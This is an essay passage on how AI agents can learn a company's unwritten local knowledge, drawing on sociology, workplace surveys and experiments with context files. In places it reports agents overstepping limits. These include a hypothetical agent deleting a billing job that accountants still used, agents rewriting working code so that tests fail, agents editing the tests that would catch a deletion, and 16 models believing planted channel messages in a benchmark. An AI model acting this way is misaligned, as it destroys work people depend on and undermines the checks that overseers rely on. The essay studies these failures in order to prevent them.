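Collins doubts that any of this is enough for collective knowledge. He argued against modern AI in *Artifictional intelligence* (2018), and summarized his case in an interview with Justin Richards by saying that human intelligence is in society rather than in the brain. A person can recognize a cricket bat because he lives among people who have cricket bats. According to Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, the central argument of Collins's book is that a machine has to take part in society, not just process data about it.

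Collins bases this partly on his own experience. He spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and learned to talk as they did by being around them. He twice passed tests in which physicists questioned him and a real physicist without knowing which was which.

Some of his evidence about machines is now out of date. In the interview, he said that Google Translate could not tell what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because it was too small. Current language models can do this easily. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that they come closer to human socialization than any earlier AI, because they learn from human language and can pick up new rules without a programmer. He now objects that they learn from the internet instead of from a society. A child learns from a small, trusting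 group that describes the world consistently, whereas a model is trained on text from every group at once, including people with fringe views, and its developers correct it afterward.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) say they think physicists learn to judge which papers to take seriously mostly in conversations that language models aren't part of. Collins once sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that criticized the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the paper's style reminded them of people who reject relativity.

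They also explain why membership has to continue. New practices, like the short lead in the early lasers, start in conversation and reach print later. By the time one is written down, others have appeared, so a model that learns from text is always somewhat behind. Being a year behind would be serious at the frontier of physics but much less so in a payroll department, where most customs outlast the people who started them.

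Collins and Thorne leave open the possibility that the barrier is temporary. They can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists, where it would pick up understanding from their talk as Collins did, though like him it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. That is a large concession, because many companies would be very happy with an agent that understood their accounts department as well as Collins understands gravitational wave physics. It also weakens the strong claim, because even if some knowledge comes only from belonging to a human group, a model might be able to belong to one.

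### Text, conversation and copies

One reply to Collins is that people put much of their social life into writing, so models can learn a good deal of it from text. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* supports this by arguing that models can have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, although *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that Davies himself denied that neural networks can. Gulick (2023) argues that deep learning undermines one of Collins's assumptions. Collins's own research also supports the reply, because he holds that thorough immersion in a group's language can substitute for practicing its craft. Baum reports that most specialists he surveyed about a decade earlier thought advanced AI would need only text or voice to interact with the world, and he suspects they were right.

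The text that models learn from mostly describes society at large. A model can learn from it how accountants generally behave in January, but not what the accountants at a particular company do.

Agents may learn that from the company's conversations, which they have begun to join. The agents in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* can read and post in company channels. Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and texts as a continuation of conversation once people know one another in person, and in many offices most conversation takes place in writing like this. The claim that nobody invites models to the discussion is therefore weaker for an office than for a physics laboratory.

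Reading an organization's conversations gives an agent only part of what members have. When a new hire says something odd, colleagues correct her, and she remembers. An agent benefits from correction only if somebody bothers to correct it and it has a working memory system. Members also know whose word to trust. The 16 models that believed the planted messages had access to the channels but lacked that knowledge, although an employee in her first week might have believed the messages too.

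Each new employee needs their own month of onboarding, but a company can copy what one agent learns to many others through shared notes or a shared trained model. Suppose teaching an agent takes ten times as long as teaching a person, or 1,670 hours instead of 167. Spread over 50 agents, that is about 33 hours each. Onboarding agents might therefore make sense even if they learned much less efficiently than people.

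Several groups are working on this. *Hivemind* describes a system by Kim and colleagues that stores records of many agents' work for other agents to reuse. It also describes one by Dhanyamraju and Raghav that some teams at one company use for coding agents, but nobody has yet evaluated how useful that system is.

Copying notes between agents spreads mistakes as easily as knowledge. If one agent wrongly concludes that files no program has read for eleven months are safe to delete, every agent with its notes may start deleting such files. Fifty employees would probably not all make the same mistake in the same week.

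Copying an agent also doesn't meet Collins's requirement of continuing membership, since a copy has only the knowledge the original had when it was copied. But copying makes the requirement easier to meet, because one agent could take part in the accounts team's conversations all year and regularly pass on what it learned to the others.

### Which route would have saved the billing job

Each route could have revealed that the accounts team used the file, but under very different conditions.

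| Route | Would it have revealed the use? |
|---|---|
| Searching the archive | Yes, if the agent matched the file's figures to last year's closing workbook |
| Past cases | Only if someone had recorded a similar mistake |
| Watching experts | Yes, if it watched the accountants at year-end; watching the engineers would not have helped |
| Memory across tasks | Only if it had worked through an earlier year-end or someone had told it |
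| Further training | Probably not, because the fact is too rare |
| Asking people | Yes, if it asked the accounts team |

The logs might also have helped the agent work out which department to ask. It found that no program had read the file for eleven months, and the cleanup took place a few weeks before year-end. If the logs went back a little further and the agent had checked what happened eleven months earlier, it might have seen that someone opened the file during the previous year-end close.

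It could also have managed without the clue by following a general habit, such as asking every department whether anyone opens these files by hand. Many careful engineers do this, and it requires no local knowledge.

Asking would be less reliable for a report that a manager opens every Monday but never acts on. The manager would probably tell the agent that he needs the report. His colleagues know he doesn't, but none of them would tell the agent until it knew them fairly well.

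## Why people leave knowledge unwritten or keep it back

An agent can search only what people have written down, and its questions help only if people answer them fully. Staff often leave what they know unwritten or answer only in part, mostly for ordinary reasons that long predate AI. A newer reason is fear that their employer will use what they reveal to replace them.

### Reasons not to write it down

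The person who writes a note seldom gets most of the benefit. A note that takes an hour a year to maintain and saves colleagues half an hour ten times a year is clearly worthwhile for the company. But if answering each question would have taken the author five minutes, the note saves her only 50 minutes a year, less than she spends maintaining it. Unless her employer rewards her for writing, she is better off answering the questions.

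In GitHub's *Open Source Survey* (2017), 93 percent of the roughly 5,500 people surveyed had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, but 60 percent of contributors said they rarely or never worked on documentation. Open-source volunteers usually have no manager who can tell them to write documentation, so companies may do better.

Experts also leave things out without meaning to, as the laser builders did. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues asked a small group of trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into a femoral artery. They compared these descriptions with a fuller account that interviewers had obtained by asking surgeons about each step and decision. The unaided descriptions left out nearly 70 percent of the fuller account. Since that account also came from surgeons, most of what was missing was knowledge that a surgeon could state when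 asked the right questions.

Documents go out of date, which discourages people from both reading and writing them. LaToza and colleagues found that Microsoft's developers often skipped design documents because they didn't trust them. People have little reason to write things down if colleagues will ask them in person anyway, and errors in documents that nobody reads go uncorrected.

Other practices survive because they are off the record. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes a large phone factory in China where workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were watching, partly because explaining them would have taken too long. When the factory hung curtains around some of its production lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent. A manual based on what managers could see would have described the slower methods.

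### Working to rule

Staff sometimes protest by working to rule, which means following the written rules exactly. Output usually falls because the job also depends on unofficial practices that the rules leave out, and staff have stopped using them.

In July 1968, a new union of American air traffic controllers, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, told its members to keep strictly to the official minimum distances between aircraft. At busy airports, controllers had often let aircraft fly closer together to keep traffic moving. The Federal Aviation Administration's historical chronology attributes large delays to the campaign. On one Friday that month, more than 1,900 aircraft around New York took off or landed late, some by as much as three hours.

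The protest didn't cause all of those delays. Airlines were scheduling more flights than the busiest airports could handle, and the following year the government capped hourly flights at five of them. Protesters can also choose the slowest reading of a vague rule, which makes the gap between rules and practice look wider than it is. So work-to-rule shows that a gap exists but gives only a rough idea of its size.

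In 1968, every controller knew both the safety standard and the usual practice, which was to ignore the standard when the airport was busy. The practice stayed out of the manual because no official could have published an instruction to ignore a safety standard.

An agent that has only the written rules always follows them, which may make it slower than its human colleagues and sometimes safer. A company that wants it to take the usual shortcuts has to authorize them first. That means admitting that the shortcuts exist and accepting the blame if one goes wrong, so some managers will prefer the slower agent.

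### Hiding knowledge from colleagues

Management researchers distinguish failing to share knowledge from hiding it. In *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2012), Catherine Connelly and colleagues defined knowledge hiding as intentionally withholding or concealing knowledge that another person has requested. Across three studies, they found that it takes three forms. In evasive hiding, the person gives a partial or misleading answer, or promises help that never comes. In playing dumb, the person pretends not to know. In rationalized hiding, the person gives a reason for not telling, such as confidentiality, which may be true. Distrust of the person asking predicted all three forms.

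Knowledge hoarding means keeping knowledge to oneself when nobody has asked for it, while knowledge hiding means withholding it from someone who has. Asking can therefore overcome hoarding but not hiding. An agent would have particular trouble with a colleague who plays dumb, because "I don't know" looks the same whether or not it is true. A person who has worked with her for years might be able to tell the difference.

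Hiding knowledge can also hurt the person who does it. In *What Goes Around Comes Around* (2014), Matej Černe and colleagues found that among 240 employees in 34 groups, those who hid more knowledge were less creative. An experiment with 132 students suggested that this happens because people who notice the hiding become less willing to share in return. An AI agent doesn't hold grudges or have gossip to share, so someone who hides knowledge from it loses less than someone who hides it from a colleague. But few people are embarrassed to admit ignorance to a machine, which may make some more open with it.

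### Are a third of workers hoarding expertise?

*More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise* (Fast Company, 2026) attributes the hoarding to workers' fear of the AI agents they are helping to train. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, describes workers withholding expertise from colleagues for a similar reason.

The figure very probably comes from a survey sponsored by Adaptavist, a consultancy. Its *'Quiet cracking' crisis* (2025) says the survey company Attest questioned 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany in August 2025. Adaptavist sells help with workplace software such as Atlassian's and monday.com's, so it benefits if employers think their staff share knowledge badly.

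The finding is milder than the headlines. According to Adaptavist's *Understanding the human cost of digital transformation*, 35 percent of workers "admit they are reluctant to share" ideas and information because they fear that AI will replace them. Adaptavist doesn't mention AI when it reports that 38 percent were reluctant to train colleagues in their personal strengths. Both results are Adaptavist's summaries, so the survey questions may have been worded differently.

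In Adaptavist's survey, 35 percent of respondents reported reluctance to share knowledge, but people often do things they are reluctant to do. Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace* nevertheless reported that more than a third said they were hoarding expertise, and HR Reporter's *Employees reacting to AI with 'knowledge hiding,' job insecurity* described them as stockpiling it. The reference to agents that workers "are being asked to train" also seems to be a later addition, since Adaptavist's published result is about replacement by AI in general. These changes in wording matter far more than chance variation, which with 4,000 respondents would move the 35 percent by only about 1.5 points either way.

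Other surveys give a mixed picture. In Adaptavist's follow-up survey of 2,500 workers, *Tackling the AI-driven 'white-collar exodus'*, 54 percent worried that AI could reduce the need for their role within five years, but 67 percent wanted their organization to use more AI. In a reader poll by the technology publication The Information, only 14 percent called workforce resistance a primary barrier to adopting agents. The poll is weak evidence against workers hiding knowledge, though, because managers are unlikely to notice when an employee leaves something out.

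### An experiment on withholding

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested the effect of the fear directly. They randomly assigned 1,039 employed Americans to watch one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that companies can train such systems on records of their employees' work, so a difference in the two groups' answers should be due to that explanation.

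Large majorities of the workers said they had expertise beyond what their employer's documents or training contained, and over 80 percent said this about dealing with clients. People who saw the explanation were more likely to say they would withhold documentation and refuse extra monitoring. Among workers who had useful information in personal email, chats or AI prompts, those who saw the explanation were about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with their employer. This effect is modest and is based on what people said they would do.

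Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that in a later version of the study, which offered real money, 41 percent of those who saw the explanation turned down $10 for the use of their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of the others. The participants did have something to lose, because many earn extra income from surveys and the researchers had asked about training an AI to answer them. Still, survey answers aren't the same as knowledge of a billing system.

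Cullen and colleagues also built a model of why withholding can be rational. It has two periods, and what workers reveal in the first improves the AI available to the firm in the second. A simplified version for one worker is

*wage* = ½ × (*y* − *a*),

where *y* is what she produces in the second period and *a* is what the firm could produce without her by using the AI. The half assumes that she and the firm have equal bargaining power. If she produces $100,000 and there is no AI, she earns $50,000. If her records train a system that can produce $60,000 without her, her wage falls to $20,000, even though she keeps her job and works as well as before. By withholding enough to limit the system to $20,000, she would earn $40,000. Withholding therefore pays if it costs her less than $20,000 in the first period.

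In the model, withholding can reduce output so much that even the firm ends up worse off than without AI. The firm could then gain by committing never to train AI on its employees' records, if the employees believed the commitment.

When the researchers offered workers a choice of policies, the most popular was a right to sell their own data, which 70 percent supported. In the researchers' model, however, this right could be worth little. If two clerks know the same things, the firm needs only one clerk's records and can make them compete until the price is close to zero. Workers can avoid this by bargaining as a group, because a refusal then withholds everyone's records. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, such as between a clerk who plans to retire next year and one who has just started.

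### Recording people at work

An employer that can't get people to write things down may try to watch them instead. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, on work-related programs and websites. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as how they navigate dropdown menus. An internal memo presented the program as a way for staff to improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Recording people this way spares them the time and effort of writing.

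Critics called the tracking software workplace surveillance under another name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*. A Meta spokesperson told heise online, in *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, that the company would use the data only to train AI and not in performance reviews. That addresses the worry about surveillance, but employees could still fear that AI will replace them. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes another memo, in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, imagined agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Fast Company reports that Meta laid off 8,000 people in May and gave AI as the reason.

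Employees often have little say in such programs. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which about 90 percent of US firms said they monitored workers in some way. Three quarters collected data this way, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out. In the experiment, workers who saw the explanation were also less inclined to agree that an employer owns everything its staff produce just because it pays their wages.

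Meta's stated purpose has little to do with local knowledge. Using a dropdown menu is a general skill that an agent could learn from any company's staff. Screenshots might also capture something local, such as an accountant opening the billing file in January, but they wouldn't show why she opened it. People may also work differently when they are recorded. If they hide their shortcuts from a manager on the factory floor, they can also hide them from software that logs their clicks.

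Employees now have larger shortcuts to hide. Harvard Business Review's *Why Employees Aren't Transparent About Their AI Usage* (2026) argues that staff used to keep quiet mainly about problems, but now also conceal solutions, such as a way of using AI to finish a three-hour task in 20 minutes. An employee who reports that method could lose the two hours and 40 minutes it saves. Fast Company compares this behavior to that of factory workers over a century ago, who deliberately worked slowly because they expected more work for the same pay if managers learned how fast a job could be done. The engineer Frederick Taylor condemned the practice. Fast Company recommends that employers say what they are collecting and why, make credible promises about jobs, keep experts in charge of correcting the system, and give those experts a share of the savings. Employees will find promises about jobs hard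 to believe if their company has just announced layoffs.

### When agents do the work people learned from

Even willing experts retire, and automation makes it difficult to replace them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, and they lose the skill when they stop. Early automated plants had supervisors who had once run the process by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

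In an office, the loss could be so gradual that nobody notices. Suppose ten people understand a billing system, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements never learn it because agents do the routine jobs. On average, about three people would understand the system after five years, and about one after ten. Agents would then have fewer people to ask, and reviewers would know less about the work they approve.

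A few recent studies support Bainbridge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. Those who asked the AI for explanations did much better than those who let it write all the code. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

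The best evidence on the other side comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool that suggested replies based on what the most successful staff wrote. When the tool went down, staff who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it. But they were still doing the job, reading each suggestion and deciding whether to send it, whereas an employee who delegates a whole task to an agent may see only the result.

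These studies all measure individual skill, and none follows a whole organization long enough to see whether its local knowledge disappears. Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, models people who delegate to AI and fail to build expertise, and finds that even a planner who accounted for the harm to others would not eliminate the problem. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions. In a survey reported in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 38 percent said that newer workers had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships because many routine interactions no longer happened. According to the survey report, this doesn't establish that AI is responsible.

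AI also creates new knowledge that organizations can lose. Mousicos (2026), in *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, describes employees who build AI workflows that sometimes span a whole organization. When one of these employees leaves, the workflows may keep running even though nobody manages them and few people are sure how they work.

However, agents record much more of what they do than people do. If an agent took over the year-end close, the logs would show a program reading the billing file, and the next agent to look for unused jobs would find that record. That agent still wouldn't learn why the accountants wanted those figures unless someone had explained the reason to the first agent, preferably before the accountants moved on to other work.

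## Writing it down for agents

Companies have started writing down local knowledge in files meant for agents, and researchers have begun to measure whether the files help. In the first results, agents with these files complete about as many tasks as agents without them. But many of the files repeated information that agents could have read elsewhere in the project, so the results are a poor test of whether it helps to write down what the code lacks.

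### What a context file contains

A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds instructions and background for a coding agent working on a project. The agent's software loads the file at the start of every session, so nobody has to explain the project again. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of the two files in 26.3 percent of the 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects it checked in October.

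A short context file for the billing system might look like this:

| Line in the file | Could an agent have worked it out from the code? |
|---|---|
| Each scheduled job has its own file in the jobs folder. | Yes, by listing the folder |
| We store amounts of money in whole cents. | Yes, by reading almost any job |
| The command "make test" runs the tests. | Yes, from the build settings |
| The full set of tests takes 25 minutes, so run only the tests for the job you are changing. | Only by running it once and waiting |
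| We round one client's prices down because its accounting software required this in 2014. | The rounding, but not the reason |
| Don't delete export_balances. Accounts opens its output by hand at every year-end close. | No |
| Before deleting any job, ask accounts whether anyone there uses its output. | No |

The first three lines save the agent a little reading. Either of the last two would have saved the accountants' file.

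Real context files seem to resemble the top of this table more than the bottom. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files and sorted a sample of 332 by hand. About 76 percent of the sample covered testing, 71 percent gave details such as code style, and 68 percent described the software's structure, but only 15 percent mentioned security. These categories don't show how much an agent could have found for itself, since an instruction about testing may be an obvious command or a warning nobody could guess.

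Zarzycki had AI models classify the statements in these files and found that 74 percent of the instructions had no stated reason. Only about 11 percent of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any rule. These percentages are rough, because the models often disagreed with a human reviewer about what a statement concerned. An instruction not to delete export_balances would have protected the file even with no reason given. But if accounts later moved to a new system, nobody could tell from the instruction alone that it no longer applied.

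### Do agents finish more tasks?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on whether agents solve more tasks with a context file. It used 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects that had no context files, and 138 tasks from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Four models, running in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, attempted every task once with no context file and once with a file that the agent had generated using its own recommended command. They also attempted the 138 tasks once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

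These are the average success rates across the four models:

| Tasks | No context file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from popular projects | 48.8% | 48.3% | |
| 138 from less-known projects | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

None of the differences from having no file was statistically significant, but the developers' files outperformed the generated ones by about 4 points (*p* = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20 to 23 percent, and developers' files by about 19 percent.

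The agents did use the context files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With context files, they also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of a project's layout didn't get them to the relevant code any sooner, evidently because they can find it without them.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeated existing documentation, so they deleted the projects' other documentation and example code and ran three of the models again. Generated files now raised the success rate by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files. However, the agents had written these files before the deletion, so some of the deleted material may have survived in them. The result supports the researchers' suspicion, but it doesn't show that an agent can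 discover knowledge that nobody documented.

The context files probably also helped less because the tasks were already described in detail. Many of the original requests in the less-known projects were vague, so an AI agent that could see the finished solution rewrote them as detailed specifications. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the requests for the popular projects in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57 to 71 percent. A good specification improved results far more than any context file, perhaps partly because it contained the local facts that a context file might have supplied. Engineers don't usually include such a specification when they ask for something like deleting the unused jobs.

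*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller experiment, also varied how the agent received the information. It used 17 tasks from three Python projects, running each one three times per condition with Codex, and 15 of them with Claude Code. The agent had either no context, the project's whole context file, or a set of topic files it could open when needed. For two of the projects, the topic files contained far more material than the context file.

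| Agent | No context | Whole file | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no measurable gain in correctness, but the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large one. Khatri estimates that it would have missed a true effect of 30 points more than 40 percent of the time, and that detecting an effect of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks.

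Khatri's look at four tasks that agents had almost solved is more informative. Khatri judged that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. That seems right for a bug in a complicated optimization. It is less clear for a task where the agent's code should have renewed a login token before it expired but instead tried again after a failure. If the maintainers had a standing preference for early renewal, one line in a context file could have recorded it. The project's real context file evidently did not settle the matter.

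The experiments also produced conflicting results on efficiency. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that a context file cut an agent's median running time from 99 to 70 seconds and its median output by 17 percent, but Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri suggests that earlier studies differed because each used a different family of agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Claude Code and Codex.

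The instructions in the files may be a better explanation. The context file for one of Khatri's projects included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23 percent sooner. This covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterward. Still, it makes sense that agents would finish sooner when warned about slow tests and take longer when told to test everything.

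### Rules that the tests don't check

An agent can pass every test and still break a rule that the project's maintainers care about. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the Python project Jinja that passed all 171 checks but lacked the required changelog entry. The paper presents a system that gathers a project's rules from its guides, settings and code, looks for counterexamples, and gives the agent the rules that survive.

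Across 121 tasks and three models, agents complied with 25 to 34 percent of the rules about tests, documentation, style and similar matters without these notes, and 33 to 49 percent with them. The share of changes that passed the functional tests also rose by 6 to 9 points, but this increase was not statistically significant, so those tests alone would not have shown a clear benefit.

Everything in the notes was already somewhere in the project. Jinja's rule about the list of changes, for example, is in its guide for contributors. So gathering scattered rules and stating them plainly can help even when it adds no new information. General documentation that another system generated from the same code made almost no difference to compliance.

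*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of giving agents facts that the code lacks, though it comes from a company that sells a product for doing so, Brief. Dillon and Varanasi gave Claude Code eight tasks in an invented company's software, with and without Brief. One task was to let users export data. The company required every export to go through an audit log, and the code contained a function for this but no sign that using it was compulsory. The agent followed 46 percent of the company's decisions without Brief and 95 percent with it, with decisions weighted by importance.

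That gain is too large to credit to the missing facts alone. Dillon and Varanasi chose decisions that an agent would naturally get wrong. The agent with Brief also got a detailed specification, advice while it worked, and a limit of 30 minutes instead of five. They write that the agent without Brief followed every decision visible in the code, but their results show it missed several, including which database library to use. More time and a specification would probably have fixed some of those mistakes.

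Facts that the code only implies are an intermediate case. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent completed only 19 percent of tasks in specialized software. Giving it all the existing code that each solution relied on produced a relative gain of 20 percent, and adding the agent's own summaries of that code produced one of only 5 percent. In one failure, the agent wrote a function that ran without errors but passed no tests. Other parts of the program required the function to register itself in a shared list, and the agent never looked for such a requirement.

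Jiang and colleagues had agents learn these requirements by practice. They removed the body of a working function, had the agent rewrite it, and compared the results of the two versions. Each difference led to a note, which the agent saw automatically when it later worked on related code. Agents with these notes completed 17 percent more tasks, in relative terms, than agents using the best alternative method. Practice can reveal what one part of a program requires from another, but not that the accounts department uses the billing file, because no program behaves differently when the accountants stop getting their figures.

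### Meta's map of its data pipeline

*How Meta Used AI to Map Tribal Knowledge in Large-Scale Data Pipelines* (Meta, 2026), an engineering post from April, reports much better results from a private pipeline with over 4,100 files in three programming languages. Agents had made poor changes to it because they didn't know, for instance, that two modes used different field names for the same operation, or that certain values marked "deprecated" must never be removed because older data depended on them.

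Meta ran more than 50 specialized AI tasks to read every file, write context files, criticize them and correct them. For each part of the pipeline, agents answered five questions, including what commonly caused failures and what knowledge was buried in code comments. The result was 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each. All the following figures are the company's own:

- The share of the code that context files covered rose from about 5 to 100 percent.
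- The files recorded more than 50 patterns that were not obvious from the code.
- In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents used about 40 percent fewer tool calls and tokens (units of text).
- Guidance on complex work that used to take about two days of research and questions took about 30 minutes.
- AI critics' average rating of the files rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5.

Six tasks is a very small sample, and the comparison measures effort, not whether the changes were correct. Meta's agents got the knowledge by reading code and comments, so most of it must have left traces there, although Meta writes that it had existed only in engineers' heads. Gathering and explaining those traces was useful, but the same method would miss a bank's request from 1998 if the only record was a lost letter.

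Meta argues that the academic results don't apply to its pipeline because researchers tested famous projects that models already know from training. Meta overlooks the 12 less-known projects that Gloaguen and colleagues used. Its pipeline is still a harder case than those projects, because it is private and its rules span several systems.

*Knowledge Activation* reports a similar effort at Yahoo, which wrote 87 files of this kind. Respondents to the paper's survey of 67 engineers estimated that the files saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Such self-estimates are weak evidence, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

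The results conflict less than they seem to. Meta measured effort and Gloaguen and colleagues measured passing tests, so a file could easily help with one and not the other. The files also added different things. Gathering rules from many places can help a good deal, but repeating documentation that an agent will read anyway can't help much. Nobody has yet run a large, independent experiment on facts that appear nowhere in the records.

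Even a good experiment could miss the value of such facts if it reported only an average. Suppose one deletion in a hundred removes a job with a hidden user. A context file that prevented all of those mistakes would raise the success rate by one percentage point, which none of these experiments could have detected. The file would still be worth writing if each mistake wasted several days.

### What to write down first

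These findings suggest that a company that wants agents to rely on its documents should write down reasons and exceptions first, because agents can usually find out what the code does by reading it. Descriptions of the code's layout can wait, or agents can produce them when needed.

Software teams already have a format for reasons. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed short "architecture decision records", each covering the situation, the decision and its consequences. *Lore* (2026) suggests putting similar information in the messages that programmers attach to each saved change. The change itself preserves the new code but loses the alternatives that the programmer rejected and why. A record for the client's odd prices might read:

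> We round this client's prices down because its accounting software rejects fractions of a cent. We considered a separate price list, but sales would have had to maintain it. Remove this when the client replaces its software.

The last sentence is probably the most valuable, because it gives a future engineer or agent a question to ask the client.

Nobody has time to do this for every line of an old system, so a sensible start is to write an entry whenever two people ask the same question, an agent makes a mistake that a colleague would have avoided, or someone with unusual knowledge resigns. Managers will need to set aside time for it.

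A constraint is safer in an automated test than in a document. For the billing system, a programmer could write a test that checks for export_balances and, if it is missing, fails with the message "Accounts uses this file at year-end; ask them before removing it." The agent would get the warning when it needed it, even if it had never opened the context file.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, show why relying on documents alone is risky. They built 40 small projects whose context files asked for one convention while the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Agents followed the outdated file in 90 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the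 projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

The tests caught most of the damage partly because Xu and Wu restored the original versions before running them. An agent that can edit the tests can remove a job and also the test that would have caught its removal. Some projects already forbid agents from weakening tests to make them pass, but a company could go further and require a person to approve changes to the tests that protect its constraints.

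Many constraints can't become tests, because no program can easily check things like whether a customer would consider a fee unfair or whether the accounts team is too busy this week for a cleanup. For these, the company needs a list of who knows what. An entry might be as short as "Year-end close: ask the accounts team lead, or Maria in audit, who ran it until 2024." Listing two contacts helps when one is away or has left. The list should also separate people who know about a subject from people who are allowed to decide about it, since an agent may mistake a helpful colleague's answer for permission.

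### Keeping it true

Each entry needs an owner and a review date. The owner should be a role or a team, because a named person may leave. The right interval depends on how quickly entries go wrong. If a share *h* of them becomes wrong each year and someone checks each entry every *T* years, the share that is wrong at a typical moment is roughly

*h* × *T* / 2,

as long as *h* × *T* is small. If a tenth of the reasons for old code go out of date each year, a yearly review leaves about 5 percent wrong. A list of contacts might decay at 30 percent a year, so a yearly review would leave about 15 percent wrong and a quarterly one about 4 percent. At ten minutes an entry, checking 200 entries once takes about 33 hours.

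Companies may find even a yearly review hard to keep up. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which about 74 percent of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed after their first save. Popular open-source projects do better, and Zarzycki found that 82 percent had edited their context files. But edits often add text and remove little. A typical change in the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied deleted fewer than 15 words, so old instructions may pile up under new ones.

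Software can do part of the checking. Meta's system regularly checks that the files named in its notes still exist and corrects references to those that don't. It couldn't use the same method to check whether the accounts department still opens the billing file. Someone has to ask the department, ideally just after the year-end close, when staff will remember.

Xu and Wu found that adding one sentence to the user's instructions largely solved the problem of outdated files. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. Agents then followed the code in 91 percent of their choices. But the documentation was wrong in all 40 projects. If a team had just written a new rule and not yet changed its old code, the same sentence would make agents copy the old mistake. Reporting the disagreement is useful in both situations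 if somebody reads the report.

### Testing the documents

A company can test whether its documents are good enough by giving a newcomer or an agent a few real tasks to do using only the documents, without help from colleagues. The laser builders' articles failed this test. The company would note each point where the newcomer or agent had to guess, since each guess shows where an entry is missing or unclear.

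Having an agent do the same tasks with and without a document can also help show whether the document is useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends testing any part of an agent system this way, by removing it and rerunning the evaluation. If the agent does equally well without the document, the document may be redundant, though it may still prevent a mistake that those tasks gave the agent no chance to make.

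For that reason, some of the tasks should be traps in which the right action is to leave something alone or ask first. An agent that deletes the billing job won't report that it had to guess. The person who sets the traps should not write the documents, or the documents will cover those traps and little else.

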